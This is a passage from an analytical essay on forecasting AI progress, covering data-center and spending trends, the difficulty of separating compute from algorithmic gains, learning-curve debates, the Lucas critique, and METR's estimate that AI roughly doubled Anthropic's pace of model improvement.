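| Computing capacity of the largest single data center | since August 2024 | 3.3x |
| World stock of AI computing power | 2025 | about 3x |
| New computing capacity added each quarter | since 2024 | 2.5x |
| Power capacity of the largest single data center | since mid-2024 | 2.3x |
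| Capital spending by the largest cloud companies | 2025 | 1.7x |

All of these figures come from Epoch AI. The two rows on single sites are converted from doubling times of seven months, from its June 2026 data, and ten months, from *AI data centers*. Dividing one annual growth factor by the other suggests that the largest sites got about 40% more computing out of each watt every year.

The row on new capacity shows the clearest slowdown. Epoch AI found in 2026 that quarterly additions double about every nine months, while in 2023 they had grown sixfold in a year. This slowdown followed a surge of orders for the H100 after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. It came before Epoch AI made the lead-time argument, so it doesn't count as a success for that argument. Growth has shown some signs of slowing further since 2024, but the change is not statistically significant and may only reflect a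 lull before Rubin, Nvidia's next generation of chips.

Reports of delayed data centers are weak evidence too. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks the chip industry, has disputed the more dramatic ones, arguing that developers announce projects before they have financing, equipment orders or a study of the grid connection. When such a project fails to open on time, we learn little about how long a serious one takes.

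Events since 2025 also exposed two gaps in the argument. First, revenue can rise quickly from products that run on existing data centers, so investors need not wait for the next one to open. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. Second, a company can take over computing power that another company has already built. Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, about 300,000 H100 equivalents, from xAI. The deal gave Anthropic more computing power with almost no lead time, but it did not add to the world's supply of chips.

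But it is too early to reject the argument. If a $30 billion project takes two to three years, the data centers that opened in 2026 began as plans in 2023 or 2024, and delays to the larger projects would show up in 2027 or later. OpenAI internally forecasts "low double-digit" gigawatts of power capacity at the end of 2027, up from 1.9 at the end of 2025. If this means 12 gigawatts, growth would slow from about 3x a year to 2.5x.

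Renting from others also has a limit. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If they started at 20% and quadrupled their compute each year while the world's stock tripled, their share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80% in five. After that, their compute could grow little faster than the world's stock. Giving more of a company's chips to a single training run is also a one-time gain, because that share cannot exceed 100%.

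To keep compute growing fourfold at that point, the industry would have to more than double its capital spending every year, starting from around $1 trillion. Epoch AI considers this feasible only if AI sharply speeds up economic growth. If spending stayed flat, the stock of chips would still grow for some years, so compute growth would slow but not stop. How that slowdown would affect AI's capabilities is a separate question.

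### The forecasts of November 2026

On November 13, 2026, SemiAnalysis cut its forecast of world spending on AI accelerators, the specialized chips that train and run models. Two secondary accounts, EconoTimes' *SemiAnalysis Cuts 2030 AI Accelerator Spending Forecast to $923 Billion* (2026) and 456X Semi-AI (2026), in *SemiAnalysis Slashes AI Accelerator Outlook*, give these figures:

| Year | New forecast | Growth on the year before | Change from old forecast |
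|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $392 billion | | almost none |
| 2027 | $627 billion | 60% | −19% |
| 2028 | $758 billion | 21% | −28% |
| 2029 | $796 billion | 5% | −41% |
| 2030 | $923 billion | 16% | −40% |

SemiAnalysis's previous forecast for 2030, made only 11 days earlier, was about $1.5 trillion. The forecast changed because SemiAnalysis revised its view of what buyers would be able and willing to pay, not because any law of technology had changed.

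It gave three reasons. The leading AI companies had added recurring revenue more slowly in the third quarter, so SemiAnalysis lowered its estimate of how much computing they could afford. Lenders and shareholders had also grown more cautious about AI infrastructure, especially projects not backed by one of the largest cloud companies. Finally, the US midterm elections had delayed 5.8 gigawatts of data center capacity due in late 2027 and early 2028. According to both accounts, revenue and financing mattered more than the delays.

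Signs of the financing trouble had appeared in October. In *SemiAnalysis创始人深度解析*, Li Jia reported on a panel where SemiAnalysis founder Dylan Patel still described demand as strong. But some smaller cloud companies were paying close to 15% on unsecured bonds, and those without a long-term customer struggled to borrow at all. Patel also pointed to shortages of memory and of the substrates that chips are mounted on.

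Epoch AI described these conditions in 2025, when it wrote that investors watch revenue and make a new spending decision at each step. Its account of returns now has better support than its account of construction times. Still, the November figures are only one firm's forecast, and SemiAnalysis remains more optimistic than most analysts about AI companies' future revenue.

### Lower spending and cheaper chips

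Spending is price times quantity, so a 40% cut in spending does not mean 40% less compute. In the revision, for example, SemiAnalysis lowered by 11% its 2026 to 2030 forecast of Broadcom's revenue from the custom AI chips it designs for large customers, but left the number of chips unchanged. It expects memory to get cheaper and Broadcom to charge less, so customers would get the same computing power for less money.

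For the whole industry, 456X Semi-AI compares spending with silicon area, the total surface of the processing chips. Area is a better guide to physical output than spending is. By 2030, the new forecast has 40% less spending than the old one but only 15% less silicon, so buyers would pay about 29% less per unit of area than SemiAnalysis had previously expected. The fall comes partly from memory prices and partly from lower profit margins at Nvidia.

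The difference also affects growth from year to year. Spending grows by 21% in 2028, close to the 1.2x in the example at the start of this section. Multiplying by the usual 1.4x for better chips would give compute growth of about 1.7x. But silicon area alone grows by 80% that year, before counting any improvement in performance per square millimeter. In 2029, when spending almost stalls, area still grows by 57%. Extrapolating the old trend in operations per dollar would underestimate compute in both years.

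The real reduction is probably somewhat larger than 15%, though. SemiAnalysis cut its forecast of power use in 2030 by about a third, mostly because it now expects future chips to draw less power than it had assumed. Chips that draw less power may also do fewer operations, which silicon area doesn't capture. Sellers may also cut prices because their customers can't borrow, rather than because supply is plentiful. In that case, compute and spending fall together, though by different amounts.

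Spending growth can also understate compute growth. Li reported that the cost of building a gigawatt of data center capacity rose from about $40 billion in 2024 to over $60 billion two years later. If computing power per watt roughly doubled over the same period, as records for single sites suggest, the cost per operation fell.

### The reply that compute is sold out

Companies that rent out AI chips report strong demand. Thoelcke (2026) collected their results in *Smaller AI Spending Forecasts, Sold-Out Computing Power* on November 12, the day before the SemiAnalysis revision. "We are largely sold out through 2027," said Michael Intrator, chief executive of CoreWeave, one of the largest of these companies. CoreWeave had about $132.5 billion of contracted revenue still to come, and prices for its older Nvidia chips had risen 30 to 50% in one quarter. Oracle was using 97.9% of its AI chips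 and renewing expired contracts at a 20% premium.

The men who run such companies and their shareholders gain from talk of scarcity, but the prices are harder to dismiss. Customers do not usually pay more for four-year-old chips when newer ones are easy to get. These results are strong evidence that demand for computing had not collapsed by the autumn of 2026.

CoreWeave's contracts are much weaker evidence about 2029. SemiAnalysis left its forecast for 2026 almost unchanged and cut its forecasts for 2029 and 2030 the most, and those years are beyond the period that CoreWeave has sold. The contracts also depend on the customers' ability to pay, and many of those customers are the AI companies whose revenue growth had slowed. Investors seemed to have similar doubts, as CoreWeave's shares were still down 23% for the year even after rising 31% in the week around its results.

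Compute can grow slowly even when chips are sold out. When scarcity raises prices, each dollar buys fewer operations. If a company triples its spending while rental prices rise by 30%, it gets only 2.3 times as much computing.

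## Separating the effects of compute, algorithms and research staff

Predicting AI progress from a compute forecast requires knowing how much models improve with more compute. Forecasters usually estimate this from past models, but the effect of compute is hard to isolate because the same budgets also paid for researchers, data and new methods, which all grew along with it. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, for example, Karthik Tadepalli cites growth of about 2.3x a year in OpenAI's staff.

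### What a regression on compute measures

A regression finds the line that best predicts one quantity from one or more others. Suppose that the true relation is

capability = constant × (training compute × algorithmic efficiency)^0.5

The exponent is an elasticity: 1% more effective compute raises capability by about 0.5%, and ten times as much raises it by a factor of 3.2. Suppose also that training compute grows 4.5x a year and algorithmic efficiency 3x. A forecaster who can't observe efficiency regresses the logarithm of capability on the logarithm of training compute alone. Each year the logarithm of compute rises by ln 4.5, and the logarithm of capability rises by 0.5 × (ln 4.5 + ln 3). The slope is therefore

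0.5 × (1 + ln 3 / ln 4.5) ≈ 0.87

This regression predicts that ten times the compute will make models 7.3 times as capable. A company that used ten times the compute with its existing training recipe would get a model only 3.2 times as capable.

Economists call this omitted-variable bias. The regression gives compute the credit for a cause that the forecaster left out:

estimated effect = true effect + (effect of omitted cause × its growth / growth of compute)

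where growth is on a logarithmic scale. The biased regression would fit the past perfectly and would keep forecasting well as long as compute and efficiency grew at their old rates. It fails when compute changes by itself. If compute stopped growing, the regression would predict no progress at all, whereas efficiency gains, if they continued, would still raise capability 1.7x a year.

An obvious remedy is to add the date to the regression as a stand-in for better methods. But if compute has grown at a constant rate, the date and the logarithm of compute contain the same information. In the example, the logarithm of capability rises by 1.30 a year, so any pair of numbers that satisfies

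(effect of compute × 1.50) + yearly drift = 1.30

fits the data perfectly. The true elasticity of 0.5 fits with a drift of 0.55, but 0.2 fits equally well with a drift of 1.00, and so does zero with a drift of 1.30.

This problem is called collinearity. Real data are less smooth, so a regression will produce an estimate, but often a very uncertain one. Compared with the case where compute and the date are uncorrelated, a correlation of 0.95 makes the standard error on the effect of compute 3.2 times as large, and a correlation of 0.99 makes it seven times as large.

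Causation can also run from better models to more compute, because better models bring in revenue that companies can spend on compute. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) describes a similar problem within a single project, where a company first tests its methods in small experiments and then uses the results to decide how much to spend on the large training run.

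The direction of the bias depends on how companies choose the size of their datasets. If those with the best methods also use the most data, a regression attributes some of the methods' effect to the data and underestimates algorithmic progress. A company with better methods might instead stop scaling early because it is already ahead, which would bias the estimate upward. Whitfill simulated both cases using real dataset sizes and dates, with the true rate of progress set at 45% a year. The regression estimated 16.5% a year when the hidden quality of methods had a correlation of 0.5 with dataset size, and 93% when the correlation was −0.5. These figures depend on how much hidden quality varies, which Whitfill had to assume.

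### Estimates from past models

The simplest way to measure algorithmic progress is to pick a level of performance and compare how much compute models needed to reach it in different years. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown did this for image recognition in 2020 and found that the compute needed fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019. In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) calculated that the result could vary by about a factor of ten between an easy threshold and a hard one. Early models need only a little more compute than later ones to pass an easy threshold, so the measured progress is smaller.

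Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, used a regression instead, on models from 2012 to 2023. They started from the Chinchilla form of the scaling law and let each parameter and each piece of training text become more useful over time at a constant rate:

effective parameters = N × e^(p × years)

effective data = D × e^(q × years)

"Algorithmic Progress in Language Models" compared about 90 versions of its statistical model by how well each predicted data it had not seen. The preferred version estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. At that rate, algorithmic efficiency rose about 22,000-fold between 2014 and 2023, while physical compute grew about a millionfold. The paper attributes 60 to 95% of the improvement in performance to compute.

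The regression shows how much faster models improved than their size and data would predict. It can't show that better methods caused the improvement, because it uses the date to represent methods. Ho and colleagues acknowledged that scale and algorithms had improved together, which made their effects hard to separate. They also couldn't distinguish better data from better use of data. No pair of models in their dataset showed an efficiency gain close to 22,000x.

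Whitfill found a sign that the bias might be large. The regression put the exponent on data at about 0.04, but experiments that hold the methods fixed give about 0.37. Since the regression divides the effect of time by this exponent, an exponent nine times too small would make progress look nine times too fast. Whitfill offers this only as a first pass. Ho and colleagues attributed the gap between the exponents to the scale of the models in their data. If the correction applied to their whole estimate, the halving time would be more than six years, which seems too long given the gains experiments have since found.

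### Gains that appear only at large scale

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to account for the 22,000x efficiency gain by measuring the contributions of individual improvements. They used ablations, removing one improvement at a time and measuring how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same error. On a small transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, most of the improvements they tested reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two.

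The savings also overlapped. Multiplying them by each other and by the gain from replacing LSTMs, an older type of network, with transformers predicted a total gain of 21.7x. When Gundlach and colleagues combined the changes in one model, the gain was 7.9x. Even with other researchers' estimates for better data and other untested changes included, the total at small scale was only 76x.

Most of the missing gain seems to depend on scale. Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers of several sizes and found that the transformer's advantage grew from about 8x at a high level of error to 29x at a lower one. A scaling law shows why this can happen. Leaving aside the error that no amount of scale removes, suppose that

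LSTM error = a × C^(−m)

transformer error = b × C^(−n)

with n larger than m. If a transformer can match an LSTM trained with compute C by using only C / f, then setting the two errors equal gives

f = constant × C^(1 − m/n)

The saving f rises with compute. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate to the compute budgets of 2023 and estimate that the switch to transformers saved a factor of 352, the Chinchilla correction to the balance of parameters and data saved another 3.7x, and improvements that work equally well at every scale saved 2.6x. These multiply to about 3,360x, or 2.1x a year. The two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale.

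A measured rate of algorithmic progress can come partly from growth in compute. Suppose a company keeps using one modern transformer design and increases its training compute 4.1x a year. Its algorithmic efficiency rises by about 63% a year when measured against an LSTM, even though the design stays the same, but doesn't rise when measured against an ordinary transformer. When the value of a method depends on compute, there is no single correct way to divide progress between algorithms and compute.

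These experiments are much better evidence of causes than a regression on past models, but only at the sizes tested. The largest model had 29 million parameters, and the 352x figure is extrapolated far beyond that. The figure is also sensitive to how well LSTMs scale, and researchers have spent far more effort tuning transformers. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the gap between the exponents by 25%, the two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the gain. Their study stops in 2023 and includes no experiments on training data.

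### Comparing models from the same company

Another way to reduce omitted-variable bias is to compare models that share a developer and a period. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, did this with 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Their regression is

log-odds of score = constant + k × log₁₀(compute) + period + developer + remainder

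where the score comes from MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, and the log-odds are ln(score / (1 − score)). The period term captures methods that spread through the whole field, and the developer term captures lasting advantages of one company.

Across all 809 models, shared methods improved efficiency by 7.5x between the first period and the last, or roughly 3.4x a year. At the frontier, compute mattered more. The log-odds rose by 2.5 between Llama 2 70B and GPT-4.5, the best models of the two periods. In the regression, compute contributed 2.9, shared methods 0.7 and developers' own methods 0.3. The remaining −1.3 reflects GPT-4.5 performing worse for its compute than the other terms predict. Below the frontier, methods mattered much more, and the compute that major developers needed for a modest score of 15% fell 50-fold.

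The split between compute and methods is less stable than these figures suggest. Mertens and colleagues also ran the regression on smaller groups of models. Applying their formula for shared progress, 10^(period effect / k), to each group gives very different results:

| Models | Number | k | Implied gain from shared methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 809 | 0.79 | 7.5x |
| Major developers | 122 | 0.89 | 2.2x |
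| Major developers, smaller half | 61 | 1.10 | 1.7x |
| Major developers, larger half | 61 | 0.47 | 51x |

The 2.2x and 1.7x figures are not statistically distinguishable from no progress, and the samples behind the last two rows are small. Still, the larger half contains the models that forecasters care about most. Using that half's k of 0.47, compute would explain about 1.7 points of the 2.5-point rise at the frontier, rather than more than the whole rise.

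The comparison also can't control for differences between models from the same company. After accounting for compute, period and developer, Mertens and colleagues found that models at the 90th percentile used compute 41 times as efficiently as those at the 10th. If companies give more compute to their more promising designs, Whitfill's bias remains. The compute figures for the largest proprietary models are estimates by outsiders, and the data exclude reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to reasoning was equivalent to about a tenfold increase in pretraining compute.

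### The effect of research staff

Staff are harder to assess than compute because they improve models mainly by finding better methods, which nobody observes directly. Tadepalli compares growth rates instead. Pooling four estimates gives efficiency growth of about 2.5x a year, with a range of 1.5x to 7.5x, while research staff grew about 2.4x. On a logarithmic scale, the ratio is

0.92 / 0.86 = 1.07

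so each doubling of cumulative research input slightly more than doubles efficiency. Whether the ratio exceeds one matters in debates about whether AI systems that do research could make progress speed itself up.

The ratio measures the effect of staff only if nothing else drove the improvement in methods. But researchers also had more compute for testing ideas, as opposed to training the final model, and Tadepalli's model leaves out this experimental compute. If experimental compute grew fourfold a year and mattered as much as staff, research input would have grown by 1.12 a year on the same scale, and the ratio would fall to 0.82.

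To predict what would happen if only one of these inputs kept growing, a forecaster needs to know how easily compute can replace researchers. Tadepalli reports estimates ranging from not at all to quite easily. This disagreement is unsurprising because companies have added both chips and researchers every year, so the data contain few cases of many chips with a small staff, or the reverse.

### The older dispute over learning curves

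Economists have argued over the same problem in manufacturing for decades. In 1936, the aircraft engineer Theodore Wright proposed that the cost of building an airplane falls as a power of the total number built so far. Many products follow this pattern, now known as Wright's law. Governments have used it to justify subsidies, reasoning that if production lowers costs, paying for more of it should make a technology cheap sooner.

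But the pattern can appear without any learning. As the economist Devendra Sahal noted in 1979, if cost falls at a steady rate a and experience grows at a steady rate g, then

cost = constant × experience^(−a/g)

whatever made the cost fall. Irregular production doesn't help as much as one might hope, because experience is a running total and smooths out the bumps. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) shows that experience is therefore hard to distinguish from a time trend, and that forecasts based on the two come out much alike. A company's stock of chips is also a sum of past purchases, so it has the same smoothness.

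Nordhaus (2014), in *The Perils of the Learning Model for Modeling Endogenous Technological Change*, added reverse causation, since lower prices lead people to buy more. In his model, learning lowers costs with exponent b, outside progress lowers them at rate a, demand grows by itself at rate d, and a 1% price cut raises sales by ε%. If production grows steadily, a regression of cost on experience gives

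measured slope = −(a + b × d) / (d + a × ε)

Suppose there is no learning, so b is zero. Outside progress cuts costs by 5% a year, demand grows by 10% a year, and ε is 1. The measured slope is −0.05 / 0.15, or about −0.33, so each doubling of experience seems to cut costs by about 20%. Wright originally found the same figure for airplanes, but in this example subsidizing production would not lower costs.

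*Can stimulating demand drive costs down?* (Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, 2020) uses US military production in the Second World War to separate learning from outside progress. Battlefield needs largely determined what the government ordered, so low prices were not the main reason for high production. Output rose quickly and then leveled off or fell. Ford's production of one armored car peaked at 400 a month in September 1943 and dropped sharply by the following spring, but labor hours per car kept falling. This suggests that accumulated experience mattered more than the current rate of production.

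They used three sets of data:

| Data | Series | Cost reduction per doubling of experience | Share of cost decline from time trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labor hours for aircraft, ships and vehicles | 152 | 14% | 33% |
| Unit costs of individual products | 523 | 4% | 60% |
| Contract prices by branch of the War Department | 10 | 7% | 54% |

Lafond and colleagues concluded that experience and outside progress contributed about equally. The correlation between experience and time ranged from 0.59 to 0.86, so collinearity inflated the standard errors by a factor of less than two. In a typical peacetime industry, the correlation exceeds 0.9.

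The labor data support the conclusion best. In the contract prices, neither experience nor time had a statistically significant effect when the regression included both, and the effect of experience disappeared when each branch could have its own time trend. The split between the two also depends on how much each factory had produced before the war. Lafond and colleagues had to estimate this, but they found it hard to push the share from time above about 70%. They also had no monthly data on research spending, so some of the apparent learning on the factory floor may be the result of research that grew alongside production.

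The armored cars were informative because orders for them collapsed while time passed and experience kept accumulating. This wartime method is hard to copy for AI because compute for the largest training runs has risen for more than a decade without a comparable fall.

### Designs that could separate the effects

Comparing models from one family, trained with the same recipe, removes much of the problem, because differences in performance then come mostly from compute. Ho and colleagues used this approach in their work on benchmarks. They estimated the gain from compute, k, at 0.18 for the original Llama, 0.20 for Llama 2 and 0.12 for Llama 3.1, and couldn't explain the drop. Estimating k for more families, such as Alibaba's Qwen models, would show whether Llama 3.1 is an exception.

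This design identifies the direct effect of compute for one recipe but misses the indirect effect, in which more compute lets researchers run more experiments and find a better recipe. The estimate of algorithmic progress still depends on which later models one compares. When Ho and colleagues followed the models with the best methods instead of the most capable models, their central estimate rose from 6x a year to 9x.

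Controlled ablations can measure how methods and compute interact. They require at least four training runs, with an old and a new recipe each tested at a small and a large scale. If the new recipe's advantage is greater at the large scale, part of its benefit depends on compute. Each recipe needs equally careful tuning at each scale, which takes a lot of compute for the large runs. Testing only at small scale takes less compute but could lead researchers to discard a method that would have helped at larger scales.

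Whitfill's other suggestion is to look for an instrument, an outside event that changes how much compute companies have without changing the quality of their methods. A fire at a chip factory might qualify if it delayed deliveries to some companies and spared others. The estimated effect of compute would be

(difference in log capability) / (difference in log compute)

between the companies that lost chips and those that didn't. Export controls are a less clean case because they give companies years to adapt. A company short of chips may assign more researchers to efficiency, so its models would suffer less than the loss of compute implies. The comparison would still show the overall effect of restricting chips, which is what a government would want to know.

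A small shock would be hard to detect because efficiency varies so much between models. Suppose this variation follows a bell curve with the 41x spread that Mertens and colleagues found. If a shortage cut compute by 40%, the comparison would need about 65 models on each side for the expected difference to reach two standard errors. If it cut compute tenfold, four on each side would be enough.

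## The Lucas critique and AI progress

A chip shortage or an export ban reduces developers' compute and can also change how they use each chip. If they use chips differently, a relation estimated beforehand no longer describes their behavior. Economists call this problem the Lucas critique, after Robert Lucas's 1976 argument about models of inflation and unemployment.

### Lucas's argument

By the early 1970s, economists were comparing government policies with large statistical models of the economy. Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, wrote the common form of these models roughly as

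next state = F(current state, policy, θ, shocks)

Policy here means settings such as tax rates, and θ stands for the numbers that describe how people behave, such as the share of extra income that households spend. Economists estimated θ from past data, then put a new policy into the equation without changing θ.

Lucas objected that households and companies look ahead when they decide what to buy or produce. What they expect depends on the rule that policymakers follow, which he described with its own set of numbers, λ. The model then needs a pair of equations:

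policy = G(current state, λ, shocks)

next state = F(current state, policy, θ(λ), shocks)

Changing the rule changes both the policy settings and θ. Data collected under one rule can be used to estimate θ only for that rule, so they can mislead anyone who wants to know what would happen under another.

His best-known example is the Phillips curve, the pattern in which unemployment tends to be low when inflation is high. Many economists read it as a menu, on which a government could choose permanently lower unemployment and pay for it with permanently higher inflation. In the model that Lucas used, sellers see the price of their own product at once but learn about prices elsewhere only later. When their price rises, they can't tell whether customers want more of their product or all prices are going up. They partly assume the former and produce more, so

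output above trend = s × (inflation − expected inflation)

and unemployment falls as output rises. Suppose that s is 0.5 and that prices have risen by 2% a year for so long that everyone expects 2%. A year of 4% inflation then raises output 1% above its trend, and data from many such years show a stable trade-off. But if the government aims for 4% every year, people will come to expect 4%. Output will return to its trend, and inflation will stay high.

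The slope s can also change, because it depends on how much of a typical price surprise comes from shifts in demand between products and how much from changes in the general price level. If the two have equal variance, sellers treat half of any surprise as real demand. If the variance of the general price level then triples, they treat only a quarter as real demand, and the trade-off becomes half as steep.

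Such mistakes can be large. Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson had estimated how much a tax credit for machinery raised investment, assuming companies expected every change in tax law to be permanent. But a company that expects the credit to end next year has a reason to buy its machines now. Using Hall and Jorgenson's figures for interest and depreciation, Lucas calculated that a frequent but always temporary credit would raise the desired stock of machines about seven times as much as a permanent one. For a credit that is off for five years on average and then on for one, the ratio is about 4.5.

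The models still forecast well over a few quarters as long as θ drifted slowly, because forecasters kept re-estimating their equations and correcting for recent errors. Lucas wrote that his conclusion was "of only occasional significance" for short-term forecasting but fundamental for comparing policies. An unconditional forecast predicts what will happen, including whatever governments and companies are likely to do. A model's good record at such forecasts is little evidence that it can predict what would happen if someone intervened to change the rules.

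Lucas also noted that some drift has nothing to do with people's responses to policy, and gave technological change as an example. If AI progress speeds up because someone discovers a better training method, the old trend line fails for a reason the Lucas critique doesn't cover.

### Replies from economists

Christopher Sims replied in 1982 that genuine changes in policy rules are rare. Governments regularly adjust taxes and interest rates, and the public has learned to expect them to. Most policy decisions therefore fit a pattern that past data already reflect, so an ordinary statistical model can give a usable forecast of their effects. On this view, the critique applies mainly when policymakers depart sharply from that pattern.

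There is also a logical difficulty, because if people forecast as well as Lucas supposed, they will give some probability to a change of rule, and their behavior before the change will already reflect that possibility. Grossman writes in *Counterfactuals, Forecasts, and Choice-Theoretic Modelling of Policy* that the economists Cooley, LeRoy and Raymon showed that the method Lucas and Thomas Sargent proposed as a replacement is open to the same criticism. Grossman suggested modeling how policymakers choose, as well as how the public responds.

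Empirical tests often found the effect to be small. Neil Ericsson and John Irons searched the literature in 1995 and found almost no studies showing that a relation had shifted for the reason Lucas gave. Arturo Estrella and Jeffrey Fuhrer compared models of American monetary policy and found that those with forward-looking expectations could be less stable than older ones. Many Keynesian economists blamed the high inflation and unemployment of the 1970s on other causes, such as oil prices.

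But these tests may have been too weak to find much. In 2001, Jesper Lindé simulated economies in which the critique mattered a good deal, and the standard test usually failed to detect it in samples as short as the real ones. The critique gives a good reason to expect a relation to shift when the rules change, but estimating the size of the shift requires evidence about the particular case.

### Moore's law when computers do the research

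The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, brought the critique into debates about the future of AI. He recalled a conversation with the inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose chart showed a $1,000 computer matching one human brain, then 1,000, then a billion. These points lay on a straight line that extended Moore's law, the regular doubling of transistors on a chip. Yudkowsky asked why the line should stay straight once there were minds with a billion times as much computing power as a human.

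Kurzweil answered that such minds were what would keep Moore's law going, and seemed to suggest that chips might become harder to improve at the same rate as their designers became more capable. Yudkowsky acknowledged that Kurzweil was answering on the spot, but saw no reason for the two rates to match. In his view, chips improve because engineers solve problems, and the doubling time measures how quickly human engineers solve them, so faster engineers should shorten it.

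To show how much depends on this, he worked out an equally naive extrapolation in the other direction. Suppose that researchers working at a constant speed double the speed of computers every 18 months. If the researchers themselves run on those computers, the next doubling takes 9 months, the one after that 4.5, and so on:

18 + 9 + 4.5 + ... = 36 months

After three years, computing speed would be infinite. Yudkowsky didn't believe this would happen, since physical limits would intervene and researchers also have to wait for experiments and factories. He concluded only that Moore's law should speed up once computers do the research.

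This use of the Lucas critique is fairly loose. In the economic version, a government changes a rule and people adapt to it. In Yudkowsky's version, the researchers become more capable without any change in policy. That is closer to Haavelmo's older point about autonomy, that a relation can fail when some other part of the system changes. Still, both are reasons to model the people and machines that produce the trend.

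The economist Robin Hanson distrusted that advice. He favored what psychologists call the outside view, forecasting from the record of similar cases and ignoring the details of the present one. For example, people predict when they will finish their Christmas shopping more accurately if they recall last year's date than if they plan each trip. Hanson counted perhaps four earlier jumps in the rate of growth (animal brains, humans, farming and industry) and inferred that after the next one, the economy would double every week to month. He too expected a break in the trend, but he wanted to estimate it from past breaks. He thought forecasters should show that invented quantities, such as the "difficulty" of chip design, work on familiar problems before using them on distant ones.

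Yudkowsky conceded that complicated models are hard to fit to limited data, but pointed out that people who use the outside view disagree about which past cases are similar. Kurzweil chose Moore's law, Hanson chose farming and industry, and an online commenter chose failed prophecies of a new world.

Tim Tyler, who took part in the same debates, raised a different objection. He pointed out that engineers had used computers to design chips for decades, so the trend already included the effect of computer-aided design. Yudkowsky himself noted that the largest processors of the time had more than two billion transistors and that engineers could no longer design them unaided.

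Tyler's point is a good one, and it narrows the claim Yudkowsky needs. If help from computers has grown by 20% a year throughout the period a trend line covers, the line includes that growth, and extending it will work as long as the help keeps growing at that rate. The line should bend only if the help starts to grow faster. The two views therefore lead to different predictions if AI suddenly takes on much more of the research.

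### METR's assessment of Anthropic

AI companies are now in such a period. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that by the second quarter of 2026, the company's engineers were each producing eight times as much code a day as before, but warns that this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

METR tried to measure how the help had affected the pace of progress. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent eleven weeks on the work between August and October 2026, interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees, and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment.

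The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into a single number. Epoch AI designed the index so that a gain of ten points should be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. The slope of the index over time has no meaning by itself, but a change in the slope indicates that progress has sped up or slowed down.

METR found that the slope since October 2025 was 1.9 times as steep as the slope from March 2024 to October 2025. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the uncertainty from the choice of models or the assumptions behind the index. When METR varied those assumptions, such as how the difficulty of tasks is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fit the data about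 equally well.

The data also included models that Anthropic had not released. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that an earlier estimate that excluded the newest of them was about 1.7x.

| Analysis | Pace since October 2025, relative to before | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9x (interval 1.5x to 2.8x) | Brinsa |
| Before adding the newest unreleased models | about 1.7x | Mowshowitz |
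| Alternative assumptions | 1.1x to 2.9x | Brinsa |
| Models from all developers | 1.4x | Bot Mutiny |
| METR's overall judgment | about 2x; 1.3x or 3x would not surprise it | Bot Mutiny |

METR gave two possible explanations for the lower figure of 1.4x. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later acceleration. Or other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, in which case the index understates Anthropic's progress relative to theirs.

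Two commentators looked for explanations that rely less on AI's own contribution. The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread begun in 2024, points to an earlier break in the trend. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90% acceleration in the best scores to April 2024, around the rise of reasoning models. In nostalgebraist's reading, each company sped up once, by about the same amount. OpenAI's models produced the acceleration that Epoch AI found, and Anthropic's sped up in late 2025. Anthropic may therefore have adopted large-scale reinforcement learning (training by trial and error on problems with checkable answers) later than OpenAI did, with a similar result.

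dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, refitted METR's chart with a one-time jump for Mythos, Anthropic's largest family of models, followed by a new slope. This matched the data quite well, and the new slope was 1.63 times the old one. A jump from moving to a larger model is a gain from scale, and it would not show that research itself had become faster.

These explanations lead to different forecasts. If Anthropic's acceleration came from adopting reinforcement learning late, the slope should now stay roughly constant. If better models speed up research, which in turn produces better models, the slope should keep rising. One year of data, with a handful of models, is too little to distinguish a one-time increase in slope from a continuing one.

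### How much of the acceleration came from AI

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It judged that factors other than AI probably mattered a good deal in late 2025, but that AI accounted for about 80% of the speedup by October 2026. Brinsa reports that METR called this a subjective estimate with substantial uncertainty. Anthropic's staff had no agreed view, and one employee thought hiring was probably the largest factor.

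Outsiders can't check the 80% figure. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so even an unredacted copy might not settle whether the figure is right.

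Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, tried to work out how much faster Anthropic's researchers would have to be to double the pace of progress. The argument in Cotra (2026), *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, starts from effective compute. Training compute has kept its old pace, so algorithmic efficiency has to supply the whole acceleration. If training compute contributed a share c of the old growth on a logarithmic scale, doubling the total requires efficiency to grow faster by a factor of

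(2 − c) / (1 − c)

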